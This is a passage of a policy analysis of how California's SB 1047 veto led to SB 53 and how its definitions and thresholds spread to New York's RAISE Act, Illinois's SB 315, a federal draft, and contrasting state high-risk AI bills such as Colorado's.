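Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so would apply strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted regulation to rest on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading and to keep pace with the technology.

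A legislator who acted on the objection about size would cover more models, while one who acted on the objection about use would exempt many uses of the models already covered. The objection about use also fits a frontier law poorly, because the same model can suggest recipes to one person and help another with a pathogen, and a thief who copies its weights can use them for anything.

Newsom had a better point about adaptability. The bill let an agency lower the computing threshold but not the $100 million floor, so a dangerous model that cost less would have remained exempt until the legislature changed the law.

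Newsom wrote in his veto message that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He did not specifically criticize the shutdown requirement, the audits, the incident reports, the checks on cloud customers or the penalties. Someone who knew only the message would have expected a successor bill to cover more kinds of model and have similar enforcement.

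Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes the bill as Silicon Valley lobbyists' top target that session and reports that it worried prominent California politicians, including Nancy Pelosi. The legislature passed it anyway, which suggests that to do better the next time, Wiener mainly needed the agreement of Governor Newsom, who was hearing from the companies.

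### The working group's report

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to study how California should regulate frontier AI. Their working group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and released the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill.

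The working group was the closest California came to policy learning. Nobody had any data on what SB 1047's duties would do, so the group looked at other industries. Tobacco companies had suppressed independent research, and energy companies had known more about climate risks than they shared with policymakers. The group concluded that the state should draw on companies' expertise but have outsiders check their claims, an approach it called "trust but verify". It also cited an index of how much AI developers disclose, on which they averaged 31 percent for how they reduce risks and 15 percent for their models' effects after release. These scores are decent evidence that the public lacks information, but much weaker evidence that a particular disclosure law would make AI safer.

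Bommasani and colleagues recommended public disclosure of safety practices and testing, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting incidents. They wanted incident reporting to start with a narrow set of harms and to combine mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. They called third-party risk assessment "essential" because outside evaluators are more numerous and varied than a company's staff and have no commercial tie to the result. Their eight principles do not include a bar on releasing dangerous models, a shutdown capability, or liability for harm.

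They largely agreed with Newsom about which developers a law should cover. They advised against thresholds based on company size, since small firms can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. They also advised against using training compute alone, because it is a poor proxy for risk and because developers were getting more out of computing power used after training. At most, training compute could serve as an easy first filter. They found thresholds based on risk tests or on a model's actual impact more promising, but there was no agreement yet on which tests to trust.

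They also reported that evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists in one evaluation, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

### From SB 53's first version to its signing

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to CoinGeek's *Newsom signs landmark AI safety bill into law in California*. The Senate passed it 37 to 0. Wiener amended the bill on 8 July, three weeks after the working group's final report, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed the new version on 16 July. The bill's official subject line that month still listed only CalCompute (a planned public computing cluster, carried over from SB 1047), foundation models and whistleblowers, probably because the safety duties were so new.

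The July version of the bill borrowed closely from the report. Bommasani and colleagues wanted the public to know how much time and access outside testers got before a model's release, whether they were independent, and whether the developer restricted what they could disclose. The bill required developers to publish all of this. The report also discussed three practical considerations in choosing a threshold: how early developers can tell that a law covers them, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. The bill directed the attorney general to weigh the same considerations, in the same order, when updating the definition of a covered developer.

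The committee then proposed more amendments, mostly to bring the bill closer to the report. The amendments required annual independent audits from 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow. They also required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model, but did not require them to have that ability. But the committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to spare startups, despite the report's advice against thresholds based on company size.

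The bill changed again on 5 September, near the end of the session. In its 11 September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed thirteen ways the bill had been narrowed since the committee last heard it, and said the changes were made "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the main provisions.

| Provision | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 before the September cuts | SB 53 as signed |
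| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue over $100 million | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million |
| Safety document | Protocol designed to meet a reasonable-care standard | Protocol in "specific detail", with no set standard | Framework describing the developer's approach, with no set standard |
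| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Developer must explain a release that poses catastrophic risk | No bar and no such explanation |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | Developer must disclose whether it can | No requirement |
| Independent audits | Annual from 2026 | Annual from 2030 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 15 days, for a narrower set of incidents |
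| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

Some of the cuts are easy to overlook. The attorney general lost the power to change who the law covers, and the Department of Technology gained only a duty to advise the legislature each year. Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments for models they use internally, but had to send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services instead. False statements about risk became lawful if the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The bill now also preempted local rules.

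A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must now publish little more than a product description for each new model, with facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. However, one change broadened the definition of catastrophic risk, which now covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, down from 100.

The penalty is also a mixed case, because SB 53's is far smaller than SB 1047's but easier to trigger. A fine of $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. For a model that used $1 billion of computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty a hundred times higher. But the state can impose SB 53's fine when a developer fails to publish its framework, follow it or report an incident, while SB 1047's percentage penalties would have required harm or an imminent threat.

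### Which lesson SB 53 reflects

SB 53 depends no less on size and no more on risk or use than SB 1047 did, which suggests that Wiener did not learn from the reasons in the veto message. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. It drops the test of training cost but adds a test of company revenue, which also measures size and is even less informative about a particular model.

SB 53 also covers only general-purpose models, a limit that SB 1047 did not have. For example, SB 1047 would have covered a model that only designs proteins if it was trained with $200 million of computing and more than 10^26 operations, but SB 53 does not. Newsom had warned about smaller, specialised models, but the law he signed a year later excludes specialised models of any size.

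There are good practical reasons to keep a compute threshold: developers can estimate the compute before training starts, and the companies that run the computing facilities may be able to confirm it, as Bommasani and colleagues noted. But those reasons applied equally in 2024. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), Newsom called the working group's report a "roadmap" and did not return to his objections about size and use. The only stated objection that clearly influenced SB 53 was the demand for evidence, which Newsom met by commissioning the report.

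The report explains much more, including the bill's focus on published safety practices, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It could also explain the narrower definition of an incident, since the working group had advised starting with few kinds of harm. It doesn't explain removing the audits, dropping contractors from whistleblower protection, or raising a revenue threshold that the working group would not have wanted at all. The growing evidence of danger doesn't explain why the duties became weaker between July and September either.

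The remaining explanation is the opposition, which the committee itself gave as the reason for the September cuts, but the opponents had asked for other changes. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet jointly objected to the revenue threshold. They quoted the working group's warning about DeepSeek and argued for rules based on a model's risk. They also asked for at least 60 days to fix violations before being penalized, more flexible reporting deadlines, and no special whistleblower rules for AI companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded these as unmet demands in September, and KQED reported that the Chamber and TechNet opposed the final bill.

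The AI developers did change position. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Meta called it "a positive step". Wiener had approached the major AI companies directly, and neither OpenAI nor Meta publicly opposed the bill, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law*, a news report reposted by meetrajeshwar (2025). Wiener seems to have learned from 2024 that the frontier developers' opposition counted. Satisfying them was enough to get SB 53 signed, even though the state's main business lobby still opposed it.

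The governor's staff may also have asked for some of the cuts. Wiener thanked the administration for "working with us to refine the legislation" in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Gutierrez's *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* reports that Newsom described the result as working with AI companies while not "submitting to industry". The public documents do not show who requested which change, so we cannot separate what the companies wanted from what the governor wanted.

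Most likely, the report determined which subjects SB 53 covers and politics determined how strict it is. It is harder to tell which of the two explains why the bar on release was left out. It was already missing in July, before the cuts, as was any duty to be able to shut a model down. The working group had recommended neither, but Wiener also had good reason to avoid the most contested parts of a bill that had just failed.

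Political lessons from a veto are also imprecise. Newsom never had to decide on a bill that resembled SB 53 but kept the audits, so nobody knows whether he would have signed one. Wiener could not tell which parts of SB 1047 had caused it to fail. A sponsor in that position will tend to remove more than necessary, because leaving in one clause too many could delay the law by another year.

### A better design or a retreat

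Supporters argue that SB 53 is a better law, not just an easier one to pass. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The company noted that it and several competitors already published safety frameworks, but that competition could tempt companies to cut back. A law that holds everyone to their published commitments reduces that temptation. This is a reasonable argument for a legal minimum, although a company that already does what a bill requires gives up little by endorsing it.

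A stronger version of the supporters' case is that methods for testing AI models were immature in 2025, so a legislature that wrote technical requirements into law might have chosen the wrong ones. A standard of "unreasonable risk" has a similar problem if experts disagree on how to measure the risk. Disclosure produces information that can support better rules later. The working group's leaders seemed to see SB 53 this way, saying in the governor's announcement that it "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

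The opposing argument is that California still relies on what companies disclose but removed most of the ways to check it. Bommasani and colleagues had written that transparency is often insufficient without such checks. SB 53 lost its audit requirement, and the committee noted that auditors and red-teamers (outside testers who try to make a model misbehave) also lost whistleblower protection, because the law no longer covers contractors. A large developer must still describe how it uses outside evaluators, but the law does not require it to use any.

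The immaturity of testing does little to justify these cuts. The audits in SB 53 would have checked whether a developer followed its own protocol, which does not require the state to know which safeguards work. Several people who commented on the working group's draft had warned that there were too few qualified evaluators and no settled standards, but the committee had already addressed this by delaying the audits until 2030. Contractors also do not need mature testing methods to report that a company is breaking its own rules.

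The arguments are more evenly balanced on SB 1047's ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, thought the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. On that reading, SB 53 kept the core of the failed bill. The lack of a reasonable-care duty in SB 53 may also matter less than it seems, since people harmed by an AI model could still try to sue under ordinary negligence law. But negligence suits usually come after the harm. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop a dangerous release beforehand, which is much more useful against a risk of mass casualties.

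SB 53 also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own commitments, so a company that promises specific tests and safeguards takes on more legal risk than one that promises to follow "appropriate" procedures. SB 1047 limited this vagueness by requiring objective terms that an outsider could check, and the July version of SB 53 did so by requiring specific detail. The final version only requires developers to describe their approach.

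## Emulation of California's law in New York, Illinois and Congress

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. By July 2026, New York and Illinois had enacted laws with largely the same definitions, and two members of Congress had released a federal draft that used many of them. Emulation, in which a state copies a policy because of who adopted it, is an obvious explanation for such quick convergence, but legislatures can also write similar laws for other reasons.

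Shared wording and shared arbitrary numbers can show that a legislature copied another's law, especially if the wording fits the new state poorly. But copying can have several motives, so it also matters whether the second legislature gave its own reasons. It would probably have some argument for a threshold it chose on the merits, but would not need one if it was following others.

New York and Illinois acted too early to learn from SB 53's effects. The act applied from 1 January 2026, and California's first summary of incident reports is due a year later. New York's governor agreed to adopt much of the text in December 2025, before any developer had to comply, and Illinois's legislature passed its version in May 2026. The two states could learn from California only that a governor would sign such a law and that the largest developers would tolerate it.

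### The RAISE Act before and after its redrafting

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) three months before SB 53 became law. In *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, Andrews reported a near-unanimous Senate vote on 12 June 2025.

The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It barred them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also covered some models made by distillation, where a developer uses a large model's outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

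Much of the wording in New York's bill came from California's vetoed SB 1047. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the bill in a database of AI laws, lists the same four kinds of safety incident in the same order. One item in both lists includes "malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of the model weights", which is part of a sixteen-word passage that the two bills share. New York's sponsors were therefore borrowing from a bill that no state had adopted, which rules out emulation. They seem to have reused a finished draft because it suited their purpose.

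Governor Kathy Hochul then had until the end of the year to act. New York governors often agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes changes to it, known as chapter amendments. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, the legislature is not legally required to pass the agreed changes but always has, and Hochul has asked for changes to about one in seven of the bills sent to her. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says that Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless its entire text was replaced with California's law. She and the Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, reached a compromise, and she signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025.

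The resulting amendment, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repealed and replaced the article that the legislature had passed in June. The new article contains all twelve of SB 53's definitions, with changes only to formatting and cross-references. California and New York now define a frontier model, a large frontier developer, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident in the same way.

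The legislative findings are even better evidence of copying. The first finding in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is that California "is leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research", and New York's first finding is the same claim about New York. Both states then list the benefits they expect from AI, including "wildfire forecasting and prevention", a phrase that had appeared in SB 1047 in 2024. A New York drafter working independently would be unlikely to choose wildfires as one of three examples, even though the state has them.

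All ten of New York's findings have counterparts among California's sixteen. New York left out both of California's references to Newsom's working group. It also left out the finding that a law should track the most advanced systems while sparing smaller companies. These findings came closest to explaining SB 53's design.

The sponsors did keep some of their own provisions, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The amended act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no such limit, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that New York's limit could help its law survive a claim that it interferes with interstate commerce. New York also requires large frontier developers to file statements of ownership and pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can issue regulations.

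SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe how it "approaches" ten topics in its safety framework. Among other changes to the copied text, New York's amended act requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" those topics. This is stricter on paper, though a court would have to decide how much detail is enough.

The deal removed New York's ban on unreasonably risky deployments and its coverage of distilled models. It also cut maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that enforcement has also been delayed until January 2027.

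### Illinois's additions

Illinois's SB 315 passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 and that the five opponents were all Republicans. The Senate Republican caucus's notice, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (Illinois Senate GOP, 2026), describes the act as modelled on California's and New York's laws.

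In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the laws' shared content the "same core regulatory template." The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk and critical safety incident as California's SB 53 does, and it requires large frontier developers to cover the same ten topics in their frameworks. Its penalties, 72-hour deadline and ownership statements follow New York's law.

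Illinois's definition of "person" is another small trace of New York's text. SB 53's definitions do not include "person", but SB 1047 and both versions of the RAISE Act define it with a long list of entities that includes a "business trust". Illinois has nearly the same list, but with a comma added to make "business, trust". The comma is more likely a copying error than a decision to regulate trusts separately.

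Illinois also requires annual independent audits and makes large frontier developers publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. Neither enacted law contained these requirements. All three states would let developers meet the reporting duty by complying with an equivalent federal standard, but Illinois will accept one only if it also requires audits.

These additions are evidence against pure copying. A legislature that wanted only the accepted form of a frontier AI law could have copied SB 53 and added nothing, especially since TechNet, a technology industry group, objected to the audit clause in committee. But the audit clause is itself partly borrowed. Illinois took most of its text from laws that governors had signed, and part of this clause from SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. The clause requires an assessment of "internal controls, including its designation and empowerment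 of senior personnel responsible for" compliance, and the same words are in SB 1047.

### The federal draft

On 4 June 2026, a few days after Illinois's legislature finished work on SB 315, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists four other House members who supported the draft, two from each party.

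The federal draft's frontier rules closely track the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The draft uses the same 10^26 compute threshold and the same $500 million revenue line for large frontier developers. A developer would have to publish a safety framework, review it annually, and report incidents within 15 days, as in California. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office shows that minor details also carried over, such as the duty to list each new model's supported languages and output modalities.

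Obernolte and Trahan also changed some of the template. Their draft would exempt any developer with revenue of $50 million or less. A startup that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing could train a model above the threshold without having to file any reports, while all three states would require it to report critical safety incidents. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident is broader than the states' because it doesn't require that anyone has already been hurt, but it leaves out models that deceive their developers. The draft would also create a licensing system for auditors and block state laws on AI model development for three years.

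The state laws shaped much of the federal draft's content, but the decision to write it came from a political bargain and a new event. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws, according to LawAI (2026), a legal research group. Trahan wrote that she was moved by the announcement of the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model from Anthropic. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers did not expect the draft to leave committee or pass the House.

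### The history of 10^26

The threshold of 10^26 computing operations is a good test of emulation because it is a round number that lawmakers could easily have set differently. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, sets a comparable threshold at 10^25.

In US policy, the threshold dates to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of models above it to report to the federal government. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that Illinois's threshold mirrors the order's. SB 1047 linked the two. The law blog Inside Global Tech observed in 2024 that the bill drew on concepts from the order.

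President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the number stayed in every later text.

| Text | Other tests for coverage | How the number could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 as passed (vetoed 2024) | Training cost above $100 million | A state agency sets it from 2027 |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Training cost above $100 million; distilled models above $5 million | No procedure |
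| SB 53 (2025) | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Yearly advice to the legislature from 2027 |
| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Yearly advice to the legislature from 2028 |
| Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | Same as SB 53 | Yearly advice to the legislature from 2029 |
| Federal draft (June 2026) | Revenue above $50 million for any duty and $500 million for the main ones | Yearly advice from a federal centre from 2028 |

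None of the state texts justifies setting the threshold at 10^26. SB 1047, SB 53 and New York's amendment all have findings, but none of those findings explains the choice. The RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 have no findings. The section-by-section summary of the federal draft does not mention the number.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because statutes rarely include reasons for their numbers, and a sponsor could have given them in a hearing. California also had advice on compute thresholds from its working group, while New York and Illinois had no comparable report of their own.

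While Biden's order was in force, states had a practical reason to use the same number, since developers already had to track it for the federal government. The revocation removed that reason, but by the end of 2025 states had a new one: California used the number. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend aligning the definition with any federal one, as far as that fits the act's purposes. If Congress enacted the draft as written, California would be aligning with a number that Congress had taken from the states, which had taken it from Biden's revoked order.

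The number also does different work in different texts. Let $C$ be the operations used to train a model and $p$ the price in dollars of one operation. Under SB 1047's main test, leaving aside its adjustment for inflation, a model was covered if

$$C > \max\left(10^{26},\ \frac{10^{8}}{p}\right)$$

SB 1047's threshold would have risen as computing got cheaper, because the bill had a cost test of $100 million as well as a computing test of 10^26 operations. At a price of $10^{-18}$ dollars per operation, the two tests coincide. If the price halves, $100 million buys 2 × 10^26 operations, so SB 1047 would no longer cover a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26. SB 53 would still cover that model because it has no cost test.

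SB 53 also counts more computing toward its threshold than SB 1047 did. A developer must add the computing used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. A model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in its first run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning crosses the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^26. SB 1047 set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. New York and Illinois copied both California's threshold and its way of counting.

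Drafters knew from the beginning that a fixed computing threshold would become outdated. An early version of SB 1047, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, would also have covered comparable models below 10^26, and the final version would have let an agency change the number. New York's June text addressed distillation, which can produce a capable model with far less computing than the threshold requires. It would have covered a model that a company had spent $20 million distilling from a frontier model, whereas the amended act covers such a model only if it passes 10^26 itself. Legislators kept the number but enacted none of these remedies, which is what one would expect if they valued it mainly because other states used it.

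### Why the texts converged

The copying is certain, but the motive is less clear. One explanation is that AI companies wanted a single standard. In April 2026, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that California, New York and Illinois could lead in "advancing aligned frameworks" and help create a "de facto national direction of travel", Dougherty reported. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market, so a company could hardly avoid all of them.

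The similarities fit this explanation well. The texts are closest where a difference would force companies to do the same work twice. A developer can work out once whether the laws cover it because the definitions match, and it can write one framework for all three states because the ten topics are the same. The laws differ more on deadlines and penalties, where differences cost companies less. For example, a developer that reports every incident to every state within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

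A state that matches another state's law to lower compliance costs has a substantive reason for doing so, which makes this closer to competition than to emulation. National Law Review explains New York's new revenue threshold in these terms, as part of "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

Hochul may also have wanted political cover. In June 2025, MultiState expected the technology industry to lobby against the RAISE Act as hard as it had against SB 1047. By December, Hochul could choose a text that another Democratic governor had signed and the largest developers had accepted. This would explain why she reportedly demanded California's law in particular, rather than just lower penalties.

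Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her signing memorandum, in which she gave a different reason, objecting that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her objection was partly fair, since the June text required "appropriate safeguards" without listing any, while SB 53 lists the topics that a framework must cover and the contents of each report. But vagueness was no reason to cut the penalties by 90% or exempt distilled models, because the June text defined both precisely. Political cover seems a better explanation for those changes, although nothing on record shows that it was her motive.

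This explanation does not fit Illinois, where Pritzker signed a stricter law than the other two and said at the ceremony that many in Washington were "captive to special interests". A governor trying to avoid risk would more likely have asked the legislature to remove the audits.

Coordination among advocates explains Illinois better. The California Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, as one of the bill's three sponsoring organisations. The project's policy director, Scott Wisor, later helped shape Illinois's SB 315. A group that works on bills in both states can reuse text from one in the other, and can keep track of which clauses the first state cut. That would explain why SB 1047's wording appears in Illinois's audit clause, though the drafters could also have found it in a public database.

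A shared adviser does not rule out emulation. Illinois's legislators knew they were following laws from two large states, and colleagues were probably easier to persuade with a text already enacted there than with a new one. But advocates appear to have used the template as a minimum to build on, while New York's governor used it to weaken a stronger bill. The same law can therefore strengthen or weaken a later one, depending on who brings it to the negotiation and what had already been proposed.

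### Frontier bills that did not pass

California's law looks more successful as a template if one counts only the states that enacted similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) compares three state laws, those of California, New York and Illinois. Michigan was also already considering a similar bill when Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A frontier bill in Utah failed in 2026 after pressure from the White House. Virginia's legislature considered a licensing system for independent AI auditors but enacted only a study of the idea.

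In Illinois, the General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), or SB 3312, followed California's law more closely than SB 315 did. It would have required the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions, much as California's SB 53 does. The Senate sent SB 3312 back to a committee on 22 May 2026, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that SB 315 cleared the legislature a week later. The two bills would have created an act of the same name, so SB 3312 was probably superseded rather than defeated. Even so, the legislature passed the bill that required more of developers instead of the one closer to California's law.

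The findings in one Illinois bill end with SB 53's closing sentence about developers "taking due care", with only the legislature's name changed. SB 315 has no findings, so this borrowed sentence disappeared.

Illinois legislators had other bills to choose from. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced by Senator Bill Cunningham, would have protected developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements. The bill used the same kind of document as SB 53 for nearly the opposite purpose, to give companies legal protection. In the House, Representative Daniel Didech introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which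 combined frontier duties and audits with rules for chatbot companies. He later sponsored SB 315 in the House, but that bill did not include the chatbot rules.

These cases are too few and scattered to give a success rate, but they suggest that party politics limits emulation. All three states that enacted frontier laws had Democratic governors and legislatures, which is consistent with DellaVigna and Kim's work on recent decades. Some Republican legislators did support these laws, including every Republican who voted on SB 315 in the Illinois House. In Utah, where Republicans control the state government, a frontier bill also faced opposition from a Republican White House, and having a tested text to copy did little to overcome it.

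## Competition between states and the repeal of Colorado's AI Act

Laws on frontier AI spread while states scaled back their efforts to regulate high-risk AI systems. Governors in Connecticut and Virginia blocked broad bills on AI in hiring, lending and housing, and a Texas legislator replaced a similar bill with a much narrower one. Colorado enacted a broad law in 2024 and repealed it two years later, before anyone had to comply. The governors mainly feared that strict rules would drive away companies, jobs or investment.

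### Competition can weaken or strengthen rules

If companies can avoid a costly rule by moving, each state has a reason to be a little more lenient than its neighbours, and the states may all end up with weaker rules than any of them wanted. The legal scholar William Cary made this argument in 1974 about Delaware, which attracted company registrations with rules that suited managers. Ralph Winter replied that investors pay less for shares in badly governed companies, so states might compete by offering better rules.

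A large market with strict rules can also lead other places to tighten theirs. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's strict car-emissions standards. Manufacturers had to meet those standards to sell in California, so they had less reason to oppose the same rules elsewhere. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar who studies the European Union's influence, added that the effect is strongest when a company cannot cheaply make one version of a product for the strict market and another for everyone else.

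Colorado has less than 2 percent of the US population, so a company could give up its customers there more easily than California's. Whether Colorado's rules affect other states also depends on what each rule requires. A vendor that writes a technical description of its software for Colorado customers can send the same document to customers everywhere. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) reports the law firm Mintz's view that vendors nationwide may have to produce such documents because Colorado customers will ask for them. But each human review of a rejected loan application costs money, and a lender can easily limit those reviews to Colorado.

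States may also wait for one another. Suppose a state values a law at $b$, and being the only state with it would cost $c$ in lost business. If the cost falls in proportion to the share $s$ of the national market already under similar rules, the state gains from adopting when

$$b > c(1-s)$$

If $b$ is 3 and $c$ is 4, adopting is worthwhile only once $s$ exceeds 25 percent. Every state might prefer a common rule and still refuse to go first. The numbers are invented, but the model shows why a bill's failure in one state can make a similar law harder to keep in another. The three states with frontier laws together make up a large part of the US AI market, but Colorado had no similar group of states alongside it.

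### Where a duty attaches

A law can bind companies based in a state or companies that do business there. Moving away escapes only the first kind.

Suppose a Denver company sells hiring software nationwide, and complying with a Colorado law would cost it $200,000 a year. If the law binds companies with headquarters in Colorado, the company can save the whole amount by moving to Dallas. If the law instead binds companies that sell in Colorado, the company can avoid the cost only by giving up its Colorado customers, which makes sense only if they bring in less than $200,000 a year in profit. A Boston competitor that sells in Colorado faces the same choice.

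The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was of the second kind. It covered developers and deployers "doing business in this state" and protected Colorado residents. Connecticut's bill used the same approach, so blocking it gave Connecticut companies no advantage over out-of-state competitors. A Connecticut vendor with customers in Denver still had to prepare for Colorado's law.

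The governors' argument is stronger for startups and employers. Startups often sell to nearby customers first, so their home state's law covers more of their business. Employers can move jobs. If a company closes a call centre in Denver and opens one in Phoenix, most of the applicants will be in Arizona. A landlord or hospital can't relocate its work this way and would be more likely to stop using the software than to leave.

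### Connecticut's bill and Colorado's law

Connecticut's SB 2 came first. The state Senate passed it 24 to 12 in April 2024, despite objections from Governor Ned Lamont, a fellow Democrat. Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024) reports that Lamont considered the bill premature, preferred a federal or multistate approach, and worried about economic development. Microsoft and IBM supported the bill, Google had moved from opposed to neutral, and the Consumer Technology Association, which represents many smaller companies, opposed it.

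Lamont then threatened a veto. The Associated Press reported in Newsday (2024) that he worried the bill might stifle innovation and make Connecticut an outlier. The bill died on 7 May, and Colorado's House advanced a similar one that night, Pluribus News reported in *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat*. Colorado's legislature gave the Colorado bill final passage the next day, the last of its session.

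The April committee version of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is closely related to Colorado's AI Act. Their clauses on a deployer's duty of care share 24 consecutive words, and both require deployers to "use reasonable care to protect consumers" from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The exceptions for self-testing and private clubs also match almost word for word.

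Colorado's version was stricter in some respects. It covered any AI system that was a "substantial factor" in important decisions about people, including a general-purpose chatbot that an employer used to rank applicants. Connecticut's would have covered only systems specifically developed or modified to make such decisions or to be a "controlling factor" in them. Colorado also required a new impact assessment every year, while Connecticut would have required one at deployment and after major changes.

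Colorado's text was weaker in other respects. Connecticut's text defined discrimination to include "unjustified" treatment, while Colorado's required the treatment to be "unlawful". Deployers were to "eliminate" risks of discrimination under Connecticut's text, but only to "mitigate" them under Colorado's. The Senate amended Connecticut's bill after the committee version, so some of these changes may have come from Connecticut rather than Colorado.

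Colorado's legislators reused a draft that another state's governor had just rejected. No state had enacted such a law, so they had no adopter to emulate, and they had no evidence yet of how their own governor would respond.

### Virginia and Texas

Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, in February 2025. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March. He wrote in *Governor's Veto* (2025) that the bill "would harm the creation of new jobs", discourage companies from investing in Virginia and make new technology harder to get in the state. He also objected to the burden on startups without large compliance departments.

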